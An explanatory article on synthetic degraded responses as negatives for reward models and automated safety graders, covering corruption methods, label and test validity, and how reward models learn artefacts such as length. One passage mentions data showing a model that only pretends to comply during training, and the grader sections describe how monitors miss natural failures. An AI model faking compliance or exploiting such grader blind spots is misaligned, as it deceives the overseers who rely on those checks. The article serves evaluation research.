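# Whether synthetic degraded responses are valid negatives for preference models and automated safety graders

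## What degraded negatives are and what would make them valid

Developers of large language models need bad answers as well as good ones. They train models to score answers by showing them pairs in which one answer is worse, and they test automated checkers by planting a mistake and seeing whether the checker flags it. Real mistakes of the right kind are hard to collect, so developers often spoil a good answer instead. The result is called a degraded response, and the procedure for producing it is called the corruption method. A fixed rule, a second model with instructions, or a person can do the spoiling.

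Suppose an adult asks a medical chatbot how much paracetamol to take for a headache. A correct answer is "Take 1,000 mg. Wait at least four hours before the next dose, and take no more than 4,000 mg in 24 hours." A rule that multiplies the first number by ten changes the opening to "Take 10,000 mg" and leaves the rest the same. That much in a single dose is enough to injure the liver.

### Preference models and graders

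A preference pair is a question with two answers, one marked as better. The other answer is the negative. Usually people read both answers and choose the better one. HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, has 160,800 training pairs labeled this way, according to *Aligning to Illusions* (2026). Nobody has to choose for the paracetamol pair, because the developer knows which answer is the degraded copy.

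A preference model, also called a reward model, learns from many such pairs to give any answer a single score. During training, a loss function compares the two scores in each pair and pushes the better answer's score above the worse one's. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe in three steps: developers train a language model to follow users' questions, collect preference data and fit a preference model to them, and then have the language model write answers and adjust it toward the ones that score well. If the preference model gives the two paracetamol answers the same score, the last step will not move the language model away from the dangerous one.

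A grader, by contrast, reads one answer, or the transcript of everything an AI agent did on a task, and returns a verdict such as safe or unsafe. Some developers train a grader on labelled examples. Others give written instructions to a general-purpose language model, which is known as LLM-as-a-judge. Prompted graders are cheap to run at scale, but they have non-trivial rates of both false alarms and misses, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out. Two figures describe how well a grader does: recall, the share of real violations that it flags, and precision, the share of its flags that are real violations. Graders and preference models can overlap, since a grader's verdicts can also serve as training scores. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) gives the example of Doctor-R1, a medical agent trained on a prompted grader's scores,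 including scores for safety.

Researchers use degraded responses both to train preference models and to test automated graders. *Aligning to Illusions* starts from pairs that people judged, whereas *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) builds negatives for a preference model by cutting sentences off halfway, shuffling text, and matching prompts with text from other examples. To test a grader, someone can submit a degraded response, such as the 10,000 mg answer, and record the verdict. In *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024) had only good texts in their production data at the travel company Expedia, so they had the language model GPT-4o alter them. In one summary, it changed a booking charge from 1,078.84 Canadian dollars to 899.50. They compared graders on sentences altered this way and also fine-tuned a grader on synthetic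 errors.

### Why developers make negatives

The obvious alternative is a natural failure, a bad answer that a model gives without being asked or altered to do so. If it comes from the model the developer is training or grading, it is an on-policy error. These mistakes are the ones that ultimately matter, but it is hard to collect enough of them. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) note in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* that violations become sparse as safety training succeeds. If one answer in 2,000 about medicines contained a wrong dose, a developer who wanted 500 wrong doses would need people who know the correct doses to read about a million answers. Even ordinary preference data, where every pair is usable, take much time and labour to collect, according to *Limited Preference Data?* (2025).

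An automated filter is of limited help in finding real failures. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, ran 2.5 million automated evaluations over six months, and these flagged 140,000 failures. In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) had a second model re-examine all the flagged cases, and it did not confirm the problem in 94% of them. The second model can also make mistakes, but an analyst working through those flags would probably have spent most of the time on answers with nothing seriously wrong. The team judged that the failures it cared about were too rare in real traffic to measure directly, and wrote its own severe cases.

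Natural failures also tend to fall into a few types. Ghafouri ran two agents on tasks in a simulated hospital record system, for a total of 1,260 runs. The benchmark's own checker accepted 587 runs, and a stricter rule-based check then flagged nine of these. In all nine, the agent was right to place no order but had never looked up the laboratory result that would justify the decision. A quarter of all runs broke at least one rule, but most of the errors were missing laboratory checks, incorrect orders and false reports of completed actions. Only three of the benchmark's 300 original tasks called for a medication order, which leaves little chance to observe a wrong dose. Ghafouri therefore added 15 medication tasks, copied correct runs and inserted one fault into each copy. This gave 416 faulty runs of eight types, with 60 examples of most types and 18 in which the dose was ten times too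 high or too low.

A degraded response also comes with information that a natural failure lacks. In the paracetamol copy, the developer knows that there is an error, what kind it is and where it is. Ghafouri could ask each grader to name the faulty step and the type of fault, then compare its reply with the record of the edit. Because the two answers match everywhere else, a difference in how a grader treats them points to the dose. Two independently written answers would also differ in length, tone and completeness. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted single errors into medical answers, and they give this as their reason for accepting examples that they admit are less representative of what models get wrong.

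### Three questions inside the word "valid"

Calling degraded negatives valid can mean that the degraded response is worse than the original (label validity), that training on it teaches a model about quality (training validity), or that a grader which catches it will also catch natural failures (test validity). A set of negatives can be valid in one of these senses but not in another.

**Label validity.** The 10,000 mg answer is plainly worse, but a rule that halves the dose would produce "Take 500 mg", an ordinary adult dose, and the developer's file would still list it as the bad answer. Sometimes the label depends on the criterion. Jing and colleagues made another version of their booking summary by adding that the charge was roughly the price of a new iPhone 14. Nothing in the customer's transcript supports that, so the sentence is unfaithful to its source. It could well be true, though,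 and they note that added facts of this kind need not be wrong.

Labels can fail more crudely when a model writes the negatives. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) asked a model for wrong answers about Turkish texts, but a forgotten setting cut its output off after five tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Ballı read the results and found that 81.0% were the beginnings of polite opening phrases. Another 12.2% repeated the correct answer word for word, leaving no worse answer for a judge to identify.

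When a rule makes the edit, a program can supply part of the evidence for label validity by comparing the two texts and confirming that something changed, as Ballı recommends. That check would pass the 500 mg copy, though, so someone who knows the subject also has to review the texts. Farrow and colleagues had 12 clinical reviewers examine 117 pairs, two reviewers to a pair, and asked whether the inserted error would change the diagnosis or the patient's management. This test is stricter than asking whether the answer got worse, because an invented citation is a defect even when the treatment stays the same.

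The original in each pair also needs checking, and how thoroughly depends on the use. A preference pair only requires the degraded copy to be worse than the original. If a grader judges single answers, the original must be correct, or a justified flag will count as a false alarm. Ghafouri admitted a run as clean only if it passed both the benchmark's checker and the stricter one. Farrow and colleagues did not verify that their original answers were free of clinical errors. That is tolerable for comparing scores within a pair, but not for measuring false alarms.

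**Training validity.** Suppose now that every label is right, and that a developer trains a preference model on thousands of answers in which the first number is ten times too large. The model can get the paracetamol pair right by marking down five-digit numbers. It need not have learned anything about paracetamol. A feature like this, which the corruption method leaves in its products and which does not itself make an answer worse, is an artefact. There is a second shortcut in the same copy, because the rule left the 4,000 mg limit standing and the answer now contradicts itself. (Ghafouri's procedure avoids some clashes of this sort: where the final answer mentions a value that the edit affects, it changes that value as well.)

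Then a user writes that she is already taking the full dose of a cold remedy containing paracetamol, and the chatbot still tells her to take 1,000 mg. This is a natural failure in which every number looks normal, and neither shortcut would lower the response's score.

The direct test of whether training on degraded responses works is to train a model on them and measure its performance on natural failures, or on pairs that people have judged. Researchers call this transfer. The most informative comparison would include a second model trained on the same number of natural negatives, since a modest result might otherwise reflect a small training set. Simpler checks can provide evidence but can't settle the question. One is to give a simple classifier only surface features, such as length, and see how many labels it recovers. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026)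 does this with public test sets. Another is to check whether the artificial errors include the model's own. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) collected 100 written-out multiplications containing a model's natural errors and estimated how often the paper's corruption method would produce exactly the same errors. A good match means that the model saw its own kind of error in training, but doesn't show what the model learned from it.

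Training validity may also hold when some labels are wrong. If one copy in ten only halves the dose to a safe 500 mg, a preference model might still learn about overdoses from the other nine. *Aligning to Illusions* tests how much mislabelling a preference model can tolerate by swapping the labels on 10% to 50% of human preference pairs before training.

**Test validity.** The tenfold copies make poor training material but could make a fair test. A prompted grader that never trained on them can't have learned from them to associate five-digit numbers with the label "worse", and once someone has also repaired the contradiction in the copy, flagging it probably takes some knowledge of doses. Conversely, tenfold overdoses mixed with subtler errors might help a preference model learn to attend to doses but still be far too easy as test items. A grader could flag every one of them and pass the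 cold-remedy answer each time. Its recall would be 100% on degraded responses and could be close to zero on the dosing failures that patients actually meet. Rohlfs and colleagues keep 570 severe synthetic cases for 21 graders, and describe the share that the graders catch as a check on severe failures, not an estimate of recall in production.

A test also has to show that the grader responded to the error, because a grader that calls everything unsafe will catch every degraded response. Chen and colleagues therefore require the verdict to change when an edit changes what is being judged, and to stay the same when it doesn't. Changing "1,000 mg" to "1 g" in the correct answer gives a neutral pair, two answers of equal quality that should get the same verdict. Ghafouri included 60 harmless edits for this purpose, such as reordered data fields and an extra zero after a decimal. Meeting both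 conditions shows that the grader reacts to this error, but not that it reacts to the errors models make unprompted.

Precision on a test set carries over to real traffic even less readily than recall, because the test set has a much higher proportion of bad answers. If a grader flags 90 of 100 spoiled answers and 5 of 100 clean ones, its precision on the test is about 95%. Among 10,000 real answers, ten of which give a wrong dose, the same rates would yield nine correct flags and about 500 false ones, a precision under 2%. Ghafouri accounts for this by recalculating precision for assumed fault rates of 1% and 5%.

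Direct evidence for test validity would come from running the same graders on degraded responses and on natural failures labelled by experts, then comparing recall for each type of error and checking whether the same graders do best on both sets. Ghafouri leaves naturally occurring errors to future work, and Farrow and colleagues study only injected ones. Natural failures are scarce, which is why developers made synthetic negatives in the first place, but this check needs far fewer of them than a training set does. The confidence intervals that Rohlfs and colleagues report for their synthetic cases give an idea of how many are needed. A grader that catches 12 out of 12 cases may have a true catch rate as low as 73.5%, while for one that catches 79 out of 79, the lower bound is 95.4%.

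## How degraded responses are made and what traces they leave

Corruption methods either edit a clean answer, leaving most of its words unchanged, or have a model write a new answer under conditions that should make it worse. Edits leave traces around the changed words. A new answer can differ from the clean one in every sentence, so a preference model has many more features it can use to distinguish the two.

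Take a user who asks how to store leftover cooked rice. A clean answer might read:

> Cool the rice quickly and put it in the fridge within one hour of cooking. Eat it within 24 hours, and reheat it until it is steaming hot all the way through. Cooked rice can contain spores of *Bacillus cereus*, a bacterium that produces a toxin if the rice stays warm. Reheating does not reliably destroy the toxin, so throw away rice that has stood out overnight.

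The table gives an invented example of what each text-based method could do to this answer.

| Method | Degraded text | What got worse | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: keep the first 30 words | "... reheat it until it is steaming hot all the" | The toxin warning is missing | Less than half the length; stops mid-sentence |
| Rule: shuffle the sentences | "... throw away rice that has stood out overnight. Eat it within 24 hours ..." | "It" now seems to mean the overnight rice | Same words and length; "the toxin" comes before its introduction |
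| Rule: multiply a number by ten | "Eat it within 240 hours" | Ten days is far too long | A person would write "ten days" |
| Rule: swap an entity | "spores of *Salmonella*" | Wrong bacterium, though the advice is still safe | *Salmonella* forms no spores, so the sentence clashes with itself |
| Model inserts a named error (reversed logic) | "Reheating destroys the toxin, so rice that has stood out overnight is safe once it is steaming hot." | Tells people to eat dangerous rice | The hedge "reliably" is gone; a model wrote one sentence of four |
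| Person edits the text | "put it in the fridge once it reaches room temperature" | The one-hour limit is gone | Very little |
| Model answers badly on request | "Just leave it in the pot, it'll be fine! Rice doesn't really go off. Heat it up whenever you get hungry." | All the advice is unsafe | Under a third of the length; chatty, with no explanation |
| Model answers a changed question (uncooked rice) | "Keep uncooked rice in an airtight container in a cool, dry cupboard ..." | It answers the wrong question | Accurate and fluent, but with a different vocabulary |
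| Weaker model answers | "You can store leftover rice in the fridge. Let the rice cool completely first. Heat the rice before you eat the rice." | No time limits and no warning | Shorter and repetitive; another model wrote all of it |

### Edits to a clean answer

A rule-based edit uses a fixed program to alter a finished answer. The program doesn't take meaning into account, so it produces broken endings, odd numbers and contradictions like the one in the paracetamol copy. A preference model trained on truncated answers could do very well by checking for a final full stop.

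The same rigidity can be useful. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a reward model on school arithmetic problems and adds negatives in which a program has altered numbers, swapped them or changed symbols. With the symbol changes, the chance that a correct solution outscored an incorrect one rose from 77% to 85%. In the fully corrupted setting, the correlation between the scores and formatting cues fell from 0.28 to 0.11. That makes sense, because an edited solution keeps the layout of the original and layout can't help to separate the two. (The scores did become less reliable as probabilities: calibration error rose from 22% to 31%.)

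A language model can make edits that fit their surroundings better. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash a question, an answer and one of four error types: reversing cause and effect, dropping an essential detail, swapping an entity, or flipping a logical relation. In their example of an omission, a database command for deleting inactive accounts loses its condition and deletes every account. They instructed the model to make minimal changes and, for omissions, to smooth over the gap. The model returned the corrupted answer with a log of its changes and a rating of how hard the error was to spot.

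*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) uses a looser prompt, which instructs the model to write a text that closely resembles the original but contains "some factual inaccuracies or unsafe content", and to give no explanations. Because the prompt doesn't specify which error to introduce, the developer has to compare the two versions to find it.

Even fluent edits can leave a trace that is hard to see in the text. A model told to insert an error will tend to choose one it can already identify, whereas many natural failures are mistakes the model doesn't recognise. A result from Don-Yehiya and colleagues fits this explanation. When they asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve answers it had corrupted, without any hint about the problem, it fixed 86.3% of them, compared with 70% of answers that real users had complained about. The gap is only suggestive, because the real complaints covered other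 kinds of problem and the automated check behind the 70% figure agreed poorly with human annotators (Cohen's kappa was 0.24, against 0.81 for the inserted errors, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement).

People can also do the editing, as they did for CriticGPT, OpenAI's model for finding bugs in code. A human editor can imitate a mistake that people make, such as waiting for the rice to cool completely. But human edits cost more than a model's, and a small team may repeat the errors that come to mind first.

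### Answers written to fit a label

Researchers can prompt a model for a bad answer without starting from a good one. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) prompted a model for both answers in each pair. For each of about 40,000 conversations, they gave the model two prompts that differed only in a few words calling for, say, a harmless or a harmful response. They kept the prompts this similar so that the answers would differ in harmlessness and in as little else as possible. They automatically labeled the answer to the "harmless" prompt as the better one. They then trained a preference model on these pairs and used it to tune LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta.

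The main comparison was with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model answers the same prompt twice and a model then picks the better answer. Human raters compared the tuned chatbots on 200 harmlessness prompts, using a scale from 1 to 8. When LLaMA-7B produced the training pairs, RLCD scored 5.62 on average and RLAIF 3.38. When a 30-billion-parameter model produced them, the scores were closer, at 4.71 and 4.29. In the 7B setting, RLCD's preference model agreed with human labels on 52.4% of harmlessness pairs, barely better than guessing, and on 64.4% of helpfulness pairs. The RLAIF preference model agreed on 35.6% and 60.6%.

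Yang and colleagues also tested whether having the model check the labels afterwards helps. It did not help with the 7B model, where GPT-4 preferred the chatbot trained on unchecked labels in 86.0% of harmlessness comparisons. With the 30B model that share fell to 54.6%, and on story outlines the chatbot trained on rechecked labels won 63.6% of the time. The 7B model was apparently better at writing a bad answer than at recognising one. Current models are much stronger graders, so the 7B result is no longer a good reason to skip the check.

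A year after RLCD, *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) based the second answer on the first. Google's PaLM 2-L writes one answer, and the procedure then sets a label for the second, "more preferred" or "less preferred". The model reads its first answer, chooses which qualities to change from a list that includes relevance, factuality and completeness, and writes a second answer to fit the label. For a "less preferred" answer to the rice question, it might leave out the overnight warning, making the answer less complete, and falsely claim that cooked rice keeps for a week.

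They tested the resulting preference models on pairs that people had judged. The accuracies below are for Gemini-Nano-1, one of four models they trained.

| Training pairs | Question answering | Summaries of Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| Human pairs only | 63.67% | 74.61% |
| RLAIF only | 56.25% | 68.75% |
| RLCD only | 60.16% | 70.70% |
| RMBoost only | 61.33% | 71.48% |
| Human + RLAIF | 61.33% | 73.83% |
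| Human + RLCD | 64.06% | 76.56% |
| Human + RMBoost | 67.97% | 77.34% |

Training on artificial pairs alone worked less well than training on human pairs, but training on human and RMBoost pairs together worked better than either. Some of that gain may come from having more data. In a pilot with seven artificial pairs for every human one, the imbalance made performance worse. Accuracy on question answering fell from 67.97% to 63.67% when the prompt simply asked for a "good" or "bad" response instead of listing qualities.

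Shen and colleagues express the difference between artificial and natural answers as a weight. Once the terms for the labels drop out, training on RMBoost pairs amounts to training on natural pairs, each multiplied by

β = P(second answer | question, first answer, label, instructions) / P(second answer | question).

β is the probability that the model gives an answer when told to make it better or worse, divided by the probability that it gives the same answer without that instruction. It is large for a clumsy error that the model almost never makes by itself, and near zero for a natural mistake that the instructions rarely produce, so that mistake hardly counts in training. If β were 1 everywhere, the artificial answers would have the same distribution as the natural ones. Under RLCD both answers come from special prompts, so β is a product of two such ratios, and the RMBoost team's estimates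 put RMBoost's median β closer to 1. The derivation assumes that the second answer fits its label. In both methods the preferred answer also tends to be longer, although RMBoost's length ratios are closer to those in human data.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) took this approach further in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. They have a model raise or lower one quality of an answer at a time, but acknowledge that other features can change with it, as when a clearer answer is also longer. To counter this, they create neutral pairs, in the sense used earlier, by attaching an unrelated question to the same two answers and labelling the pair a tie. If the question is about tax returns, neither of the rice answers is useful, so a preference model that still favours the longer one is responding to something other than quality. The method improved average accuracy by up to 5.4%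 on RewardBench, a public test set of answer pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning.

### A good answer to a different question

In *RLCD* and *RMBoost*, the prompt calls for a bad answer, and the result can sound careless. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues avoided this in *Self-Taught Evaluators* (August 2024) by changing the question. They had the model Mixtral answer 20,582 user instructions, then write a closely related but different version of each instruction and answer that as well as it could. They used the second answer as the negative for the original instruction.

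The researchers used these pairs to train Llama-3-70B-Instruct as a grader that explains its reasoning before it picks a winner. In each round, the current grader judged every pair up to 15 times. They kept one judgment per pair that chose the intended winner, then retrained the grader on those judgments. Over five rounds, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 88.3%. The same procedure with human-labelled pairs reached 87.0% at best. Agreement with people on MT-Bench, another test of chatbot answers, rose much less, from 77.8% to 78.9%.

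The team also compared changing the instructions with asking directly for a bad answer. Training on the negatives from changed instructions, which were better written, gave 83.8% on RewardBench, against 80.7% for the directly requested ones. Both beat the untrained model. Changing the instructions leaves a trace, though, because it shifts the answer's topic. A grader can reject the uncooked-rice answer by comparing its words with the question, so such pairs probably give more practice in spotting answers that miss the point than in spotting false statements.

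In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the method by combining 17,000 changed-instruction pairs with 5,000 mathematics pairs, in which the negative was a model's own attempt that had reached the wrong result. The grader received its full reward only if it picked the right answer in both orders of presentation. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 93.3% on RewardBench. It improved on its starting model from 65.7% to 72.9% on pairs where one answer is verifiably correct, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on human preferences from the website Chatbot Arena. A smaller version gained more on the Chatbot Arena preferences, rising from 56.4% to 60.3%. Because training mixed natural failures in mathematics with changed instructions, these totals can't show how much each contributed.

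### Weaker models and steered models

A developer can also give the same unaltered question to two models of different sizes and use the smaller model's answer as the negative. The errors in that answer occur naturally, but they come from a different model than the one being trained. Model size alone determines the label, even though the smaller model will sometimes give the better answer.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter model with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, then trained a larger language model on the pairs without a separate preference model. The larger model matched Tülu 3 across 11 benchmarks. Tülu 3 is an open model whose training pairs came from much stronger models, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports that models can also learn reasoning from pairs produced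 by weaker models. Both results concern language models that write answers, and a preference model trained on the same pairs might learn something different.

When the two answers in a pair come from different models, any difference in the models' styles can act as an artefact. Geng and colleagues showed how far training can amplify a small difference. They made pairs in which the preferred answer had three bold section headings and the other had two. Before training on these pairs, the model wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer. Afterwards it wrote 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. When it was trained on pairs in which both answers had three headings, it wrote 6.1.

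In activation steering, the developer looks for a pattern in the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that goes with an unwanted behaviour, and strengthens that pattern while the model writes. The question and the model's weights stay the same. Deshpande and colleagues use steering to produce synthetic data. Steering too weakly may leave the answer acceptable, and steering too strongly can make it repetitive or incoherent, so the traces depend on the strength used.

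### When the label is wrong

All these methods assign the label before anyone has read the result. The label can be wrong, for instance, when the edit leaves the answer acceptable. Don-Yehiya and colleagues checked 96 corrupted answers by hand and found that 92.2% of the 64 answers to hard technical prompts were really wrong, compared with only 59.4% of the 32 pieces of creative writing. They left creative writing out of their main results. Fiction is harder to spoil because a change such as renaming the hero usually makes a story no worse.

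Automatic filters let through some inserted errors that aren't actually errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a manual audit of 40 errors inserted into scientific papers that had passed such filters. The auditor judged 33 valid, two not errors at all and five ambiguous. With a sample this small, the 95% interval for the true share of valid errors is roughly 68% to 91%. Altered claims had the lowest share of valid errors, at seven out of ten. One difficulty was that the rest of the paper may not contradict an altered claim, which makes the claim unsupported but not provably wrong.

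A safety-trained model may refuse to write a harmful answer. If the user's request was itself harmful, the refusal is the better answer but gets labeled as the worse one. *RLCD* largely avoided this by using models without safety training. Published refusal rates are scarce, but Ballı's results show how a study can go wrong when nobody reads the model's output. Truncated Turkish answers made one grader look 32 percentage points less accurate in Turkish than in English. The gap persisted when the sample grew from 50 to 500 items and disappeared once the output limit was fixed.

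Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 model-written negatives for each combination of model, language and prompt before computing any statistics. If 30% of the negatives are faulty, reading 13 gives a 99% chance of seeing at least one that is faulty. If 10% are faulty, the same chance requires reading 44, and by the same formula, seeing a refusal when the refusal rate is 2% would require 228. Ballı also tested the text comparison for rule-based edits on 50 sentences, and it caught all 20 copies that still matched their originals.

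Developers can also screen for traces of the writing process. For *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 wrote examples of a model that only pretends to comply during training. Filters rejected texts that had the wrong length or format, nearly duplicated another text, or repeated parts of the writing instructions. The negatives include 75 pairs in which the model discusses the threat of retraining at length and still upholds its values, so that a mention of training doesn't reveal the label.

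The clean answer may already be wrong before it is degraded. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took their clean answers from OpenAI's o3 and assumed they were valid because the model is strong. Validation in *Time to REFLECT* (2026) includes checking that the original doesn't already contain the intended failure at the place of the edit, and annotators mark each edit as valid, invalid or ambiguous. An error elsewhere in the original could still go undetected. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) uses five tests that combine a model's review with automatic checks. Among other things, they check whether the edited version fits the whole context and whether the original contradicts it. Of 300 records, 275 passed all five tests, but the 300 had already been selected from a larger set, so the remaining 8% is not the failure rate of the corruption method.

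In *RMBoost*, a model compared the two answers in each pair, and the team dropped pairs where its preference didn't match the intended label. This removed about 25% of RMBoost pairs and under 5% of RLCD pairs. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to RLCD changing only one quality at a time. A rejection only means that the label and the model disagree, and either can be wrong. Without the filter, accuracy fell slightly on question answering, from 67.97% to 67.41%, and stayed the same on summaries.

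The filter in *Self-Taught Evaluators* is much more lenient, because a pair survives if any one of 15 judgments agrees with the label. If a label is wrong and the grader rejects it 90% of the time, 15 independent judgments would still have a 79% chance of including at least one that agrees with it. The filter also discards correctly labelled pairs that the grader gets wrong every time, which may be the most useful ones for training it. Srivastava and colleagues instead keep the pairs on which an existing preference model is uncertain or wrong. This favours mislabelled pairs as well as difficult ones, so they verify the labels first.

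## What a preference model learns from clean and corrupted pairs

The label on a training pair shows which answer is better but not why. A preference model can use any feature that separates the two answers to match the label, whether it is an error in the advice or a trace left by the corruption process.

### The pairwise loss

The usual loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

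Here x is the question, y⁺ is the better answer, y⁻ is the worse one and r(x, y) is the score. The margin is the better answer's score minus the worse one's. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns the margin into the probability that y⁺ is the better answer. This is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. A margin of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13, while a margin of −2 gives a probability of 0.12 and a loss of 2.13, so the loss is largest when the model confidently prefers the worse answer.

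The score usually comes from a language model with one extra layer. As Lambert describes it, the model processes the question and answer together, and a linear layer converts its internal state at the last token into the score.

The pairwise loss depends only on the margin between two answers' scores. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to the paracetamol question would leave the loss unchanged, a property that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves in general form. The added constant doesn't affect how answers to one question are ranked, but it can affect which answers pass when a developer applies one cut-off to many questions. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) kept the top-scoring 30% of a mixed pool of answers. A small model that had also learned each question's average rating picked answers that people rated 0.18 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, than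 those picked by a model trained with the pairwise loss. A preference model with a cut-off is therefore a doubtful substitute for a grader, regardless of which negatives it was trained on.

### What the best possible score measures

Suppose that clean answers to a question come from a distribution p, and that degraded answers come independently from another distribution q, as when a model writes a bad answer from scratch. Someone now sees two answers, a and b, without the label. Either a is the clean one, which has probability p(a)q(b), or b is, which has probability p(b)q(a). Therefore

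P(a is clean) = p(a)q(b) / [p(a)q(b) + p(b)q(a)].

Dividing the top and bottom by p(a)q(b) gives

P(a is clean) = σ(log [p(a)/q(a)] − log [p(b)/q(b)]).

The average loss is lowest when the model's probability, σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), equals this true probability. The best score is then

r(x, y) = log [p(y|x) / q(y|x)] + c(x),

where c(x) is the constant for each question that the loss leaves open. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a method that trains a language model on pairs without a separate preference model, uses a reward of the same form. Its ratio compares the tuned language model with the model before tuning.

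The formula measures how much more often an answer appears among the clean answers than among those the corruption method produces. It contains no term for whether the answer is true or safe. An example is the user who already gets a full dose of paracetamol from a cold remedy and asks how much to take for her headache. The frequencies below are invented, and the constant is zero.

| Answer | Share of clean answers | Share of degraded answers | Best score |
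|---|---|---|---|
| "Take no more paracetamol" (correct) | 60% | 2% | 3.4 |
| "Take 10,000 mg" (typical degraded answer) | 0.01% | 40% | −8.3 |
| "Take 1,000 mg" (natural failure) | 5% | 0.05% | 4.6 |

The natural failure gets the highest score because it sometimes appears among the clean answers, while a model told to write a bad answer exaggerates and hardly ever produces it. The preference model would give a probability of 0.77 that this failure is better than the correct answer. That would be the right probability that the failure is the clean answer, which is what the model was trained to predict. When negatives are written independently, it is therefore worth checking the clean answers for natural failures before training.

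This result assumes a network flexible enough to represent the ratio and enough data to estimate it. It doesn't determine the score for a failure that occurs in neither set. That score depends on how the network generalises from other answers, and it may be wrong.

### When the degraded answer is an edit

An edited negative depends on the clean answer next to it, so the derivation changes. Write k(b|a) for the probability that the corruption method turns a into b. The log odds that a is the clean answer are now

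log [p(a)/p(b)] + log [k(b|a)/k(a|b)].

The left-hand term compares how common the two texts are among clean answers. The right-hand term compares the two directions in which the edit could have run. The tenfold rule turns "1,000 mg" into "10,000 mg" and never does the reverse, so the odds are infinite and training can widen the margin without limit. Swapping two random sentences is as likely to undo a swap as to make one. In that case the right-hand term is zero, and the model learns which order of sentences is more usual. (For some corruption methods no set of scores can match these odds on every pair, and the trained score is a compromise.)

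Anything the two copies share has much less influence. If the original answer ignores the cold remedy, the edited copy ignores it too, and the pair gives no direct signal about that omission. Independent negatives could have raised the omission's score, as in the table, but edits leave it mostly unchanged. Edited pairs also never compare one original with another, so the loss doesn't determine whether a careful answer should outscore a careless one. The few features that do differ within an edited pair may differ in the same way in every pair.

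### Two features and one label

A small example shows how the model divides the credit. Let the score be a weighted sum of two features:

r = w_q × quality + w_a × artefact.

The last layer of a standard preference model computes a weighted sum of thousands of features, which also change during training. Suppose the corruption method cuts off the ends of answers, and in every training pair the clean answer is one point better and 200 words longer. With length measured in hundreds of words, the pair differs by (1, 2), where the second number, length, is the artefact.

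The margin is m = w_q + 2w_a. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss, so each step adds the learning rate times 1 − σ(m) to w_q and twice that amount to w_a. Starting from zero with a learning rate of 1, the weights become (0.5, 1) after one step and about (0.58, 1.15) after two, and they stay in the ratio 1 to 2 throughout training. At (1, 2), the margin on a training pair is 1 + 4 = 5, which gives a probability of 0.993.

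Suppose one natural answer is one point better than another and 100 words shorter. They differ by (1, −1), so the margin is 1 − 2 = −1 and the model ranks the better answer lower, giving it a probability of only 0.27. Further training on the same training pairs makes this worse, because at weights (2, 4) the margin is −2.

Other weights fit the training pairs just as well:

| Weights (quality, length) | Margin on a degraded pair (1, 2) | Margin on the natural pair (1, −1) |
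|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| (1, 2) | 5 | −1 |
| (0, 2.5) | 5 | −2.5 |
| (−1, 3) | 5 | −4 |

The last model lowers an answer's score for being good, yet its loss on degraded pairs is identical to the first model's. Testing on a held-out tenth of the pairs wouldn't reveal this, because the same corruption method produced them and they also differ by (1, 2), so all four models would score 100%. A larger training or test set of the same kind wouldn't help either. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this: when quality and an artefact are perfectly correlated, preference data can't show whether the artefact affects the label.

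Varying the damage can help. Suppose the corruption removes 50 words in half the pairs and 400 in the other half, and lowers quality by one point in all of them. Gradient descent would eventually settle near a 2 to 1 ratio of quality weight to length weight, because the pairs with little difference in length are harder and come to dominate the loss. The model would then rank the natural pair correctly.

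### When the score trains a language model

A language model trained on these scores may write answers that don't contain the artefact. If the artefact is a missing final full stop, for example, current models will rarely produce it, because they rarely stop mid-sentence. When no answer contains the artefact, its term is the same for all of them and cancels out when they are compared. A preference model with weights (1, 2) then still ranks the answers correctly, but with a margin of 1 for each point of quality, compared with 5 on the test pairs. A preference model with weights (0, 2.5) gives every answer the same score, so the language model has nothing to learn from.

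In a real network, the scores would still differ slightly by chance. Some training algorithms divide scores by their spread, which would make these chance differences produce as strong a training signal as meaningful ones.

Length is more dangerous than a missing full stop because a language model can write answers longer than any in the training pairs. At weights (1, 2), another 100 words raise the score as much as two points of quality, so the language model learns to pad its answers.

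### What label swapping adds

*Aligning to Illusions* swapped the labels on up to half of its human preference pairs and showed that accuracy can leave a lot undetected. Both answers in each pair are natural text, with no artefacts from a corruption method. The experiment therefore shows what happens when labels carry less information about quality, but not what a model learns from such artefacts.

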